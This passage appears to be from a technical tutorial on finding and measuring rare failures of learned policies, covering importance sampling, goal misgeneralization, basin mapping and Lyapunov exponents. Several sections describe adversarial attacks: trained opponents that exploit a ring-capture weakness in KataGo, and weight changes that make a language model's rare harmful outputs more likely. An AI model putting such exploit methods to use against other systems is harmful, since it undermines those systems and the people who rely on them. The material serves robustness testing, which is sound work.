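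The mean can also rank two policies in the wrong order. A second policy that scores 250.5 in its good runs but crashes twice as often averages about 249.80, which is higher than the first policy's mean. A much heavier crash penalty would correct the ranking, but no 100-run test could then give an average close to the true mean. If a crash scored −100,000, the first policy's true mean would be 149.75, but 100 runs would average 250 with no crashes and −752.5 with one.

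### How many clean runs are enough

Counting crashes is more informative. A policy that fails with probability $p$ in each run gets through $n$ runs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.001$, the tester needs 2,995 runs without a crash. For small $p$ the number is close to $3/p$, so a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. If one run crashes, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in all to support the same claim. The 95 per cent is the test's chance of rejecting a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average, so such a policy would still pass one time in twenty.

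Showing that a simulated humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 runs takes about 330,000 runs without a fall, more than the 300,000 that Uesato and colleagues used to train theirs. They also imagine a car maker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and by the same formula, showing this takes about 300 million miles without a crash.

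The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the policy stays the same, and that test runs start in the same mix of conditions as deployment runs. On the lava floor, 2,995 runs without a failure from the usual starting cell bound the failure rate only for runs that start there. If one deployment run in fifty starts in the bottom row, where the policy gets stuck, the real failure rate is 2 per cent.

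### Learning where to look

A tester needs far fewer runs if each one starts where a failure is likely, but a good policy fails too rarely for the tester to learn where those starting points are. Uesato and colleagues identified likely failures using data from training, when earlier versions of the policy had failed much more often.

For the humanoid, the researchers used the last 200,000 training runs to train a second network that estimated the probability of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. To search for a failure of the finished policy, they drew 10,000 starting poses at random and ran the policy only from the pose with the highest predicted probability. They repeated this with fresh poses until the humanoid fell. They did the same with a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the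 track and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

The table gives the expected number of runs before the first failure, for the median of five policies.

| | Random starts | Starts that led to failure in training | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | No failure found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying old failures is simpler and often helped too. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle every start that once made it fall and still fell from others, so replay would miss its remaining failures.

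The search uses the predicted probabilities only to rank poses, so it would select the same pose even if they were all ten times too high. It does, however, rely on earlier versions failing in similar places to the finished one. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the training data contain no examples of it, and the search will probably miss it.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that learns from the current policy's failures and updates its predictions as the policy changes. The system uses a learned risk score to choose the terrain, pushes or scenes on which to train a robot policy further. It then uses the retrained policy where the risk score is high and, in most of the tasks, keeps the old one for ordinary conditions. Failure rates fell by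 59 to 67 per cent in walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8 to 25 per cent on benchmarks for policies that follow written instructions.

Training on more varied rare cases can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones, which gave the researchers a reason to keep the old policy. In a small classification experiment with two training sets of equal size, the set with more varied rare cases raised accuracy on unfamiliar rare cases from 45.4 to 77.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4 to 70.8 per cent. Anyone who retrains a policy on failures found by a search should therefore test it again under ordinary conditions.

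### From found failures to a failure rate

A directed search deliberately picks hard starts, so the share of its runs that fail is far higher than the failure rate in deployment. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Let $d(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in deployment and $q(x)$ its probability in the search. Let $c_i$ be 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it didn't. The estimated failure rate is

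$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i.$$

Suppose 1 per cent of starts are hard, and the policy fails in 10 per cent of runs from those and never from the rest. The true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. In 1,000 ordinary test runs, about 10 begin from a hard start and one fails. If a search begins half of its 1,000 runs from hard starts, about 50 fail. Each failure has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. The two estimates are the same on average, but the second varies much less from test to test because it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

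A tester who needs to find only one failure should keep trying the most dangerous start, but estimating the failure rate requires a search that covers every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $d(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$. If two starts are equally common and one is four times as likely to lead to failure, the search should choose that one twice as often.

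Nobody knows $f$ exactly, so they used the predictor in its place. They counted how many runs it took for the estimate to land within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The count was 750 instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. They had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million ordinary runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

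They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The directed estimates led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor rule.

#### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

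Suppose that, in the previous example, one in every 2,000 runs from ordinary starts also fails. The true failure rate is then about 0.15 per cent. There is a 78 per cent chance that none of the search's 500 runs from ordinary starts fails, which leaves the estimate near 0.1 per cent. If one does fail, it has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and raises the estimate to about 0.3 per cent. If the search had given only 1 per cent of its runs to ordinary starts, the weight would be 99, and a single failure would add almost 10 percentage points. The formula would still be right on average, but most tests would underestimate the risk and a few would greatly overestimate it.

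A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\lambda$ of the runs exactly as in deployment. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$, which is 10 if a tenth of the runs are drawn this way. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) samples this way to bound the failure rate over a chosen set of starting states. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does so to test language models on tasks they almost always get right. Their errors cluster in particular regions of the input space, and the test repeatedly shifts its sampling towards inputs that have produced errors so far.

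The safeguard does not remove every difficulty. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when the failures fall into several separate regions. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, note that the variance of the estimate can be infinite without safeguards, and that even a finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable answer from a fixed number of runs. Reporting the largest weights along with the estimate is therefore useful, because a result that depends on two or three heavily weighted runs deserves little trust.

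Sometimes a failure comes from the agent's own random choices rather than its starting state. A language model picks each word at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer many millions of times and a harmful one once. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights to make the rare event more likely, then correct for the change by importance sampling. They tested the method on over 300 events for which they had independent probability estimates to compare with. Some of these events had a probability of one in a billion, for which ordinary testing would need about 3 billion clean runs. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards.

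### A wrong goal that earns the right reward

Every search so far covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and a policy that has learned the wrong goal can pass in all of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agents that ran past the coin had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels of the game CoinRun. In all of those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so no number of successful runs on them could distinguish the two goals. A failure predictor trained on the same levels would have learned about the game's obstacles but nothing about what happens when the coin is somewhere else.

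Moving the coin revealed the failure, but it did not show whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. The experimenters then made that wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward, which helps to train the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the reward estimator had learned different substitutes for the coin.

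Other tests showed the same pattern. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines would both have earned reward in training, so whether this choice was an error depends on what the designers intended. Another agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that it could not use.

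Unlike reward hacking, this failure lowers the training reward itself when the right feature changes, so it is easy to see in a test that includes that change. More varied training also helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. In mazes, however, an agent trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

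*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward there. But someone had to supply those levels. All these remedies depend on knowing which feature to vary, so a tester should list what stayed constant throughout training and change one item at a time.

### Opponents trained against superhuman Go programs

In a game, the other player creates the difficult conditions, so a search for failures can train an opponent. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against frozen copies of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but had no direct access to its parameters. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and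 moved on to stronger ones as it started to win, using earlier versions much as the humanoid search did.

Training the first attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones that form a ring. This attacker took about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation and won all 1,048 games against the repaired program playing without look-ahead.

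KataGo normally looks ahead before each move, and more search made it harder to beat. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the original program lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

Amateurs can beat the attacker. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring of stones. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from recorded games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

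#### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the attack. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used just 32 search steps, but it succeeded again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One had an attacker and KataGo take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which is better suited to relating distant parts of the board.

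| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Same, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against the final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version drops from 65 to 27 per cent when the defender's search rises to 65,536 steps. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 per cent of games when its opponent used 4,096 steps. But each defence worked much better against existing attacks than against new ones, and the new attackers often needed a small fraction of the computation used for the defender.

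Most of the new attacks also exploited the same weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer classed the attacks on the nine-round defender and the vision transformer as variants of the ring strategy. A human player sees only slight differences between the variants and can learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo's training had not carried over from one variant to the next. Another attack on the December 2023 version was entirely new. It made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and won 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps.

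Good results against recorded attacks may therefore not carry over to new ones. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two designs in one network. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. This is real progress on a known weakness, but the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also withstood old attacks and then lost to new ones.

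### When a search finds nothing

A reproducible failure proves that a policy can fail in deployment, provided the same conditions can arise there. This requirement is easy to overlook in cooperative games, where a partner can ruin any score by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used a search that rules out such sabotage. The search still found a partner with which a policy scored 4.6 in the cooking game Overcooked, compared with 240 when the policy played with a copy of itself.

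A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the search itself may have been poor. During the nine rounds of training, three attackers did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. Those versions looked robust until the ninth attacker beat all of them, even when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

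An attacker's training settings can also determine the result of a test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended policies and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers against one policy overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another. A tester who reuses the attacker that worked best on a previous policy may therefore fail to detect that a new one is fragile.

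*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a policy goes wrong, without training an opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an attacker in a two-player game against policies from several methods, including some that train against a population of opponents. The population-trained policies were harder to exploit than a policy trained alone, but the attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

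A search that finds no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate if the tester draws some runs at random from the deployment distribution. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 of 10,000 runs this way and uses the predictor to choose the rest. If none of the 1,000 fails, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in deployment is below 0.3 per cent, however bad the predictor is. If the other 9,000 runs are also clean, they strengthen this claim only as far as the tester has reason to trust the search.

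## Finding where a policy's runs end

A search for failures finds them one at a time. On a small grid, where every run of a deterministic policy ends in a loop, a short program can instead find all the loops and the cells that lead to them:

1. Pick a cell without a label and follow the policy from it, recording each cell on the way.
2. If the run returns to a cell recorded during this same run, the cells from that one onward form a new loop. Label the whole path with the name of that loop.
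3. If the run reaches a cell that already had a label from an earlier run, give the whole path that label.
4. Continue until every cell has a label, then count the cells under each one.

On the lava floor, when the policy that gets stuck in the bottom row starts at the right-hand end of that row, it visits all five cells before repeating one, so the program can label the whole row from a single run. The program looks up the policy's move once per cell, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

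### Loops that compete with the goal

Dash applied this method to policies that had to reach many goals. The agents moved on an open 8 × 8 grid and earned a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. A small neural network estimated the future reward for each combination of cell and goal, and the policy moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimate. After 500 training runs, Dash switched off exploration and tested every start with every goal, allowing 16 steps each time. Training with 20 random seeds gave 1,280 combinations of policy and goal, each with its own map of successors. Four variants, including a 12 × 12 grid and a grid with a narrow passage, brought the total to 7,760 maps.

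The policies were weak, succeeding in an average of 44 per cent of tests in the main setting, with success rates from 26 to 67 per cent across seeds. One policy had reached the goal in 49 per cent of its last 100 training runs but succeeded in only 26 per cent of the full test.

Dash defines *local goal support* as the share of cells next to the goal from which the policy moves into it. If a goal has four neighbours and the policy enters from two of them, its support is 0.5. If the support is zero, no run from elsewhere can reach the goal, because its last step would have to come from a neighbour. Dash counted a goal as failing if the policy reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starts, and predicted failure whenever the support was 0.5 or less. In the main setting, this rule flagged 672 goals, of which 619 failed (a precision of 0.921). It missed 47 of the 666 goals that failed (a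 recall of 0.929).

About 52 per cent of the goals in the main setting failed, so the rule did much better than flagging every goal. On the 12 × 12 grid its precision was 0.939, but 78 per cent of goals failed there, so flagging every goal would have had a precision of 0.78. The rule needs at most four look-ups per goal, which would save a lot of work in a large state space. On grids this small, however, listing every basin also takes little work.

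High support doesn't guarantee success. Of the 1,864 goals that every neighbour led into, at least 322 could not be reached from more than a quarter of the starts. One policy reached a goal from every cell on the grid, but when the goal was a diagonally adjacent cell, its runs from most starts ended in a loop in the upper part of the grid. Dash sorted all 7,760 maps by the sizes of their basins.

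| Pattern | Rule | Share of maps | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal dominates | Goal's basin covers at least 75% of cells | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| One competitor dominates | Another basin covers at least half the cells, and more than the goal's | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Fragmented | Neither of these, and two cells picked at random have at least a 30% chance of lying in different basins | 24.5% | 24.4% |
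| Contested | All remaining maps | 4.0% | 55.4% |

The success rates follow almost directly from the rules, since a small goal basin means few successes. The table is still useful because it separates policies with one large trap from those with many small ones. Dash suggests that the two kinds may need different repairs, such as weakening a competing loop in one case and changing the agent's exploration in the other, but does not test any repairs.

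### When repetition is a trap

The list of endings is correct only if the state includes everything that affects the next step. Some policies have a memory, so an agent that returns to the same cell may act differently the second time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, therefore treated the environment's state and the policy's memory as one joint state. They trained policies on mazes and video games and preserved the memory when the environment reset after each run. Once an agent had adapted to a task, its memory settled into a stable loop as the agent solved the task repeatedly. These loops accompanied success, so a tester should check whether a loop passes through the goal before calling it a trap.

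A language-model agent that keeps its full history never returns to exactly the same joint state, because the history grows with every step. Researchers therefore have to look for weaker signs of a loop. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier tool call and got the same result. On average across six models, 59.5 per cent of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of the rest. This gap does not prove that loops cause failures, because hard tasks could cause both. A repeated call also does not prove that the agent is stuck, since many agents later try something else. Chen and colleagues used those recoveries as training examples.

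Their experiments do show that an agent's memory strongly affects how often it loops. A model with 8 billion parameters looped in 29.0 per cent of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3 per cent when the software summarised older steps to save space. In another test, the researchers removed the record of the latest call from the history, and the chance that the model repeated that call rose from 3.3 to 48.8 per cent. Without the record, the agent's situation was almost the same as when it first made the call.

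Simpler detectors count visits. In *PokeRL* (2026), an agent that plays Pokémon Red counted as looping if it visited one tile or repeated one pattern of actions too many times. This happened in 41.2 per cent of 1,000 runs, and in 4.7 per cent after the researchers added a system to discourage loops. A limit on visits also flags an agent that only lingers, so the drop alone doesn't show that the agent got stuck less often.

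### Continuous and very large state spaces

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list them all. *Simple cell mapping* divides the states into cells by cutting each axis into equal intervals, and treats every state in a cell as if it were at the cell's centre. The motion can then be followed from centre to centre through a finite list of cells. *Cell mapping description for digital control system with quantization effect* (2007) applies this method to digital controllers.

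Rounding to the centre of a cell can produce false traps. Suppose the cells are 10 centimetres wide and a slow robot moves 4 centimetres towards its goal on each step. A robot that starts at the centre of a cell is still in that cell after one step, so the method rounds its position back to the centre and treats it as stopped. Every cell on the way looks like a trap, even though the real robot always reaches its goal.

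In *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction*, Datseris and Wagemakers (2021) avoid this problem by following the exact motion and using the cells only to record where it has been. When a run has landed in previously visited cells 100 times in a row, their program treats the run as having reached an attractor. It then follows the run further to map the attractor's cells and gives them all one label. Later runs that reach those cells get the same label, so even a long loop counts as one attractor. The user doesn't need to know the number or location of the attractors in advance, as long as the grid is large enough to contain them.

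The grid soon becomes impractically large as variables are added. With ten variables and 21 intervals for each, it has about 17 trillion cells, more than an ordinary desktop computer can store. For such systems, Datseris and Wagemakers recommend drawing starting states at random and estimating the fraction that leads to each attractor.

### A histogram of final states

Nasir and Zenati also sample starting states, but they find attractors more simply. They run the policy from many random starts for a fixed number of steps and count the number of runs, $h(s)$, that finish in each cell $s$. Cells with high counts are likely attractors. From this histogram they calculate a score called Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength (ASAS), which compares the peaks outside the goal with the peak inside it.

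1. Find the highest count in any cell of the goal region, $h_{\text{goal}}$.
2. Find every local peak outside the goal region, meaning a cell with a higher count than its neighbours.
3. Choose a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and keep only the peaks whose count is at least $\alpha \, h_{\text{goal}}$.
4. Add the counts of those peaks and divide by $h_{\text{goal}}$:

$$\text{ASAS} = \frac{1}{h_{\text{goal}}} \sum_{p} h(p).$$

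The score is 0 if no peak passes the threshold and infinite if no run finishes in the goal. Nasir and Zenati regard a score above 1 as a critical lack of robustness.

A peak can also form where runs merely pass through slowly. A second score, Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength (TASAS), accounts for this by restarting the policy at each remaining peak $p$. The *escape ratio* $E(p)$ is the share of restarted runs that reach the goal within a second step limit. Each peak then counts only in proportion to the runs that did not escape:

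$$\text{TASAS} = \frac{1}{h_{\text{goal}}} \sum_{p} h(p)\,\bigl(1 - E(p)\bigr).$$

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 runs and the goal is a single cell where 400 of them finish. Three other peaks have counts of 120, 60 and 20, and the remaining 400 runs are scattered over cells that are not peaks. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a peak needs a count of at least 40, so the one with 20 drops out. ASAS is (120 + 60)/400 = 0.45. The tester then restarts the policy at the other two peaks. If 90 per cent of the restarts escape from the peak of 120 and none escape from the peak of 60, TASAS is

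$$\frac{120 \times 0.1 + 60 \times 1}{400} = 0.18.$$

Most of this score comes from the peak of 60, the only one from which no run escapes.

### How the two scores can mislead

If the tester raises $\alpha$ to 0.2, a peak needs a count of 80. The peak of 60 no longer counts, and TASAS falls to 12/400 = 0.03, even though the policy still gets stuck there as often as before. Nasir and Zenati do not report the $\alpha$ used for their published scores, the number of runs, the size of the histogram cells or the step limit for escapes.

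The threshold also rises with the goal's peak, so larger traps can go undetected when a policy usually succeeds. In an extreme case, 520 of 1,000 runs finish in the goal cell and ten separate traps hold 48 runs each. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the threshold is 52, so both scores are exactly 0 although 48 per cent of the runs are stuck.

Another problem is that the formula uses only the highest cell in the goal region but adds up all the other peaks. Suppose the goal region in the original example has four cells and the same 400 arrivals are spread evenly among them. The highest count in the goal is now 100, which lowers the threshold to 10, so all three other peaks are included. ASAS rises from 0.45 to (120 + 60 + 20)/100 = 2.0, far above the critical level, though the policy succeeds just as often.

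| Case | Threshold count | ASAS | TASAS | Runs that finish in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, α = 0.1 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Same runs, α = 0.2 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 40% |
| Same arrivals over four goal cells, α = 0.1 | 10 | 2.0 | At least 0.72 | 40% |
| Ten small traps, α = 0.1 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Dividing the total number of arrivals in the goal by the number of runs would remove the effect of spreading those arrivals out, but it would not fix the treatment of loops, which also spread their runs over several cells. If a tester starts the lava-floor policy once from each of the 22 cells and stops after 100 steps, 17 runs finish at the goal, three in the bottom left corner and two in the cell beside it. Only the corner is a local peak, so ASAS is 3/17, or about 0.18, and leaves out two of the five runs in the loop. After 101 steps the two cells have swapped counts,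 so the peak is in the cell beside the corner.

The published algorithm begins every restarted run from the same point. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, all those runs are identical, so the escape ratio can only be 0 or 1. A ratio of 90 per cent, as in the example, then requires starting from different states within the cell. That is impossible on a grid where each cell is a single state, so one restart there is enough.

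### Choosing the horizon, the cells and the starts

If the horizon is short, slow runs are still on their way to the goal when the tester counts where runs end, and they form peaks that look like traps. Doubling the number of steps distinguishes the two, because these peaks shrink while peaks at real traps do not. A tester can also record when each run reaches the goal and plot the share that has arrived against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the horizon is too short. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) calls the share that returns within a given time *finite-time basin stability*. In Dash's main setting, the goal's basin was on average larger than the set of successful starts by almost exactly one cell, the goal itself, so the 16-step limit caused hardly any failures.

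Recording a stretch of each run, rather than only its final state, also helps identify loops. *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (2026) describes a method that groups runs by features of their recorded motion. The user chooses how much of the beginning to discard and how long to record after that. With suitable choices, the method can also find places where runs linger before moving on. Whether such a place counts as a trap depends on how much time the task allows.

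When resets are frequent, overall performance may not show that a policy gets stuck. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), an agent had to make a simulated humanoid stand up. Without resets, it stayed for a long time in what appeared to be one small region. Random resets moved it out of such places. A policy that will run continuously therefore needs some long tests without resets.

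Cells that are too large can merge separate endpoints. A robot that always stops 3 centimetres short of a socket may count as a success if the goal cell is 10 centimetres wide. Datseris and Wagemakers tested a system in which two of the three attractors were so close together that a grid with fewer than 100 points along each axis would have merged them. If the cells are very small, each one contains only a few runs, and chance produces many small peaks. Small cells can also split the arrivals at the goal among several cells, which raises ASAS, as in the example. Repeating the calculation with cells half as wide shows whether the result depends on their size.

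In a two-dimensional histogram of a system with more than two variables, two attractors may look like one if they differ only in a variable that the histogram omits, such as speed.

What the result means depends on how the starting states are chosen. The lava-floor policy reaches the goal in every run from the usual start, but in only 77 per cent of runs when the start is drawn uniformly from all cells. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) distinguishes between drawing starts broadly enough to reveal every possible outcome and drawing only those that can occur in practice. Both are worth doing, since the broad sample finds traps and the practical one estimates how often the policy will fall into them.

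### Reporting the basin share

Neither ASAS nor TASAS gives the fraction of runs that get stuck, so a tester should report the goal's *basin share* beside them. This is the probability that a run reaches the goal and stays there, given a stated distribution of starts. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, call the same quantity *basin stability*. Their estimate takes four steps: draw $N$ independent starts, follow each until its ending is clear, count the $M$ runs that reach the desired attractor, and divide. If the true share is $S$, the standard error is

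$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}.$$

For 1,000 runs and a share of 40 per cent, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the number of variables, so a more complex robot doesn't need a larger sample, although each run may take longer to settle. Reporting the share of runs that end in the largest trap as well shows whether most failures end in the same place. Small traps, like other rare failures, take a larger sample to find.

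If every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) corrects for this by adding one imaginary run that counts as half a success and half a failure. For 200 successes in 200 runs, the estimate becomes 99.75 per cent with a standard error of about 0.35 points. The formula for clean runs in the previous section gives a more conservative result, an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

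Rounding errors in the simulation can matter when the border between two basins is very intricate. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with different numbers of decimal digits. Some individual runs ended in a different attractor, but the share of the 1,000 runs ending in each attractor mostly stayed within one standard error. In a second system, where the basins are mixed together at every scale, the shares changed by up to 50 per cent. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at a lower precision and checking that the difference is smaller than the standard error.

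When the policy or the environment involves chance, a trap may not be permanent, because a run may eventually escape by luck. If the lava-floor agent has a 1 per cent chance on each step of slipping out of its loop, it stays there for about 100 steps on average, which is the whole length of a run. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) extends the basin share to such systems by drawing both the starting state and the length of each run at random, then counting how often the run ends in the desired region. The same formula gives the standard error, but the result now depends on the chosen distribution of run lengths, so the tester should report that distribution with the result.

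## Measuring how fast nearby runs separate

The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* (FTLE) measures how quickly neighbouring runs separate over a fixed number of steps. The basin share gives only the fraction of starting states that lead to the goal, so it doesn't measure how a small error affects a run. A gust of wind or a wrong sensor reading can shift a robot from one run to a neighbouring one. The error hardly matters if the two runs stay together, but if they move apart, the robot may end up somewhere nobody expected.

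### From the flow map to a rate

The calculation starts from the flow map $\Phi$, which takes a starting state to the state $N$ steps later. If the state has two coordinates, a small change in either starting coordinate can change both final ones. The *Jacobian* collects these four rates of change in a matrix:

$$J(s) = \frac{\partial \Phi(s)}{\partial s}.$$

A small error $e$ at the start becomes an error of about $J(s)\,e$ at the end. Errors in some directions grow more than in others. The largest growth factor is $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(J^{\mathsf T}J)}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. The FTLE turns this factor into an average exponential rate per step:

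$$\text{FTLE}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \ln \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\bigl(J(s)^{\mathsf T}J(s)\bigr)}.$$

A positive value means that some small errors grow, and a negative value means that all of them shrink.

Nobody can differentiate a flow map on a grid, so Nasir and Zenati compare neighbouring cells instead:

1. From every cell outside the obstacles, follow the policy for $N$ steps and record the endpoint.
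2. For each cell, subtract its endpoint from the endpoint of its right-hand neighbour, and do the same for the neighbour below.
3. Use the two differences as the columns of $J$.
4. Find the largest eigenvalue of $J^{\mathsf T}J$, take half its logarithm and divide by $N$. If the eigenvalue is zero, leave the FTLE at zero.

Suppose that after 20 steps the right-hand neighbour's run ends 9 cells from where the original run ends, while the lower neighbour's run ends in the same cell as the original. The largest growth factor is 9, and the FTLE is ln(9)/20, or about 0.11. If the lower neighbour's run instead ends in the same cell as the right-hand neighbour's, a diagonal error grows the most, by a factor of $9\sqrt{2}$, and the FTLE is about 0.13.

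The FTLE depends on the number of steps. Two runs that have stopped in different places separate no further, so their FTLE falls from 0.11 to 0.055 if the tester doubles the horizon from 20 to 40 steps. On the lava floor, the run from the usual start passes above the pool, and the run from the cell below that start passes below the pool. For this pair alone, the FTLE is about 0.27 after three steps. After six steps both runs have reached the goal, and the procedure gives zero.

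The procedure also never gives a negative value on a grid, because two endpoints either coincide or lie at least one cell apart. Runs that merge therefore get a value of zero, just like runs that stay one cell apart.

In a continuous space, the tester can start neighbouring runs much closer together than on a grid. Allshouse and Peacock (2015), in *Refining and classifying finite-time Lyapunov exponent ridges*, compared spacings on a flow whose exact answer they could calculate. A spacing of one millionth of a unit worked best, and rounding errors spoil the result if the spacing is too small. They warn that the approximation can fail when neighbours do not stay close during the run. On a grid, the spacing cannot go below one cell, and two runs that finish 9 cells apart are no longer close.

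### Ridges and where they come from

Fluid dynamicists use the FTLE to study how currents carry material such as spilled oil. A map of the FTLE over all starting positions often contains narrow bands of high values, called *ridges*. Two drifters that start on opposite sides of a ridge can end up far apart. George Haller proposed that these ridges mark the strongest repelling *Lagrangian coherent structures*, which are lines or surfaces that move with the fluid and organise how it mixes. According to *FTLE for Flow Ensembles by Optimal Domain Displacement* (2024), Shadden and colleagues later showed that the longer the time window, the closer ridges come to being lines that move with the fluid.

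*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) applied the idea to vehicles that steer through a simulated current with two rotating eddies. The vehicles could add a speed of at most 0.1 in each direction, while the current reached about 0.31, so they could not simply drive straight to the goal. One policy came from reinforcement learning, but most came from model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of the plan.

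The ridges divided the starting positions into regions, and the cost of reaching the goal was similar within each region. Two groups of vehicles that started close together on opposite sides of a ridge took different paths to the same goal and built up very different costs. Two other groups started far apart inside the same region and met on the way.

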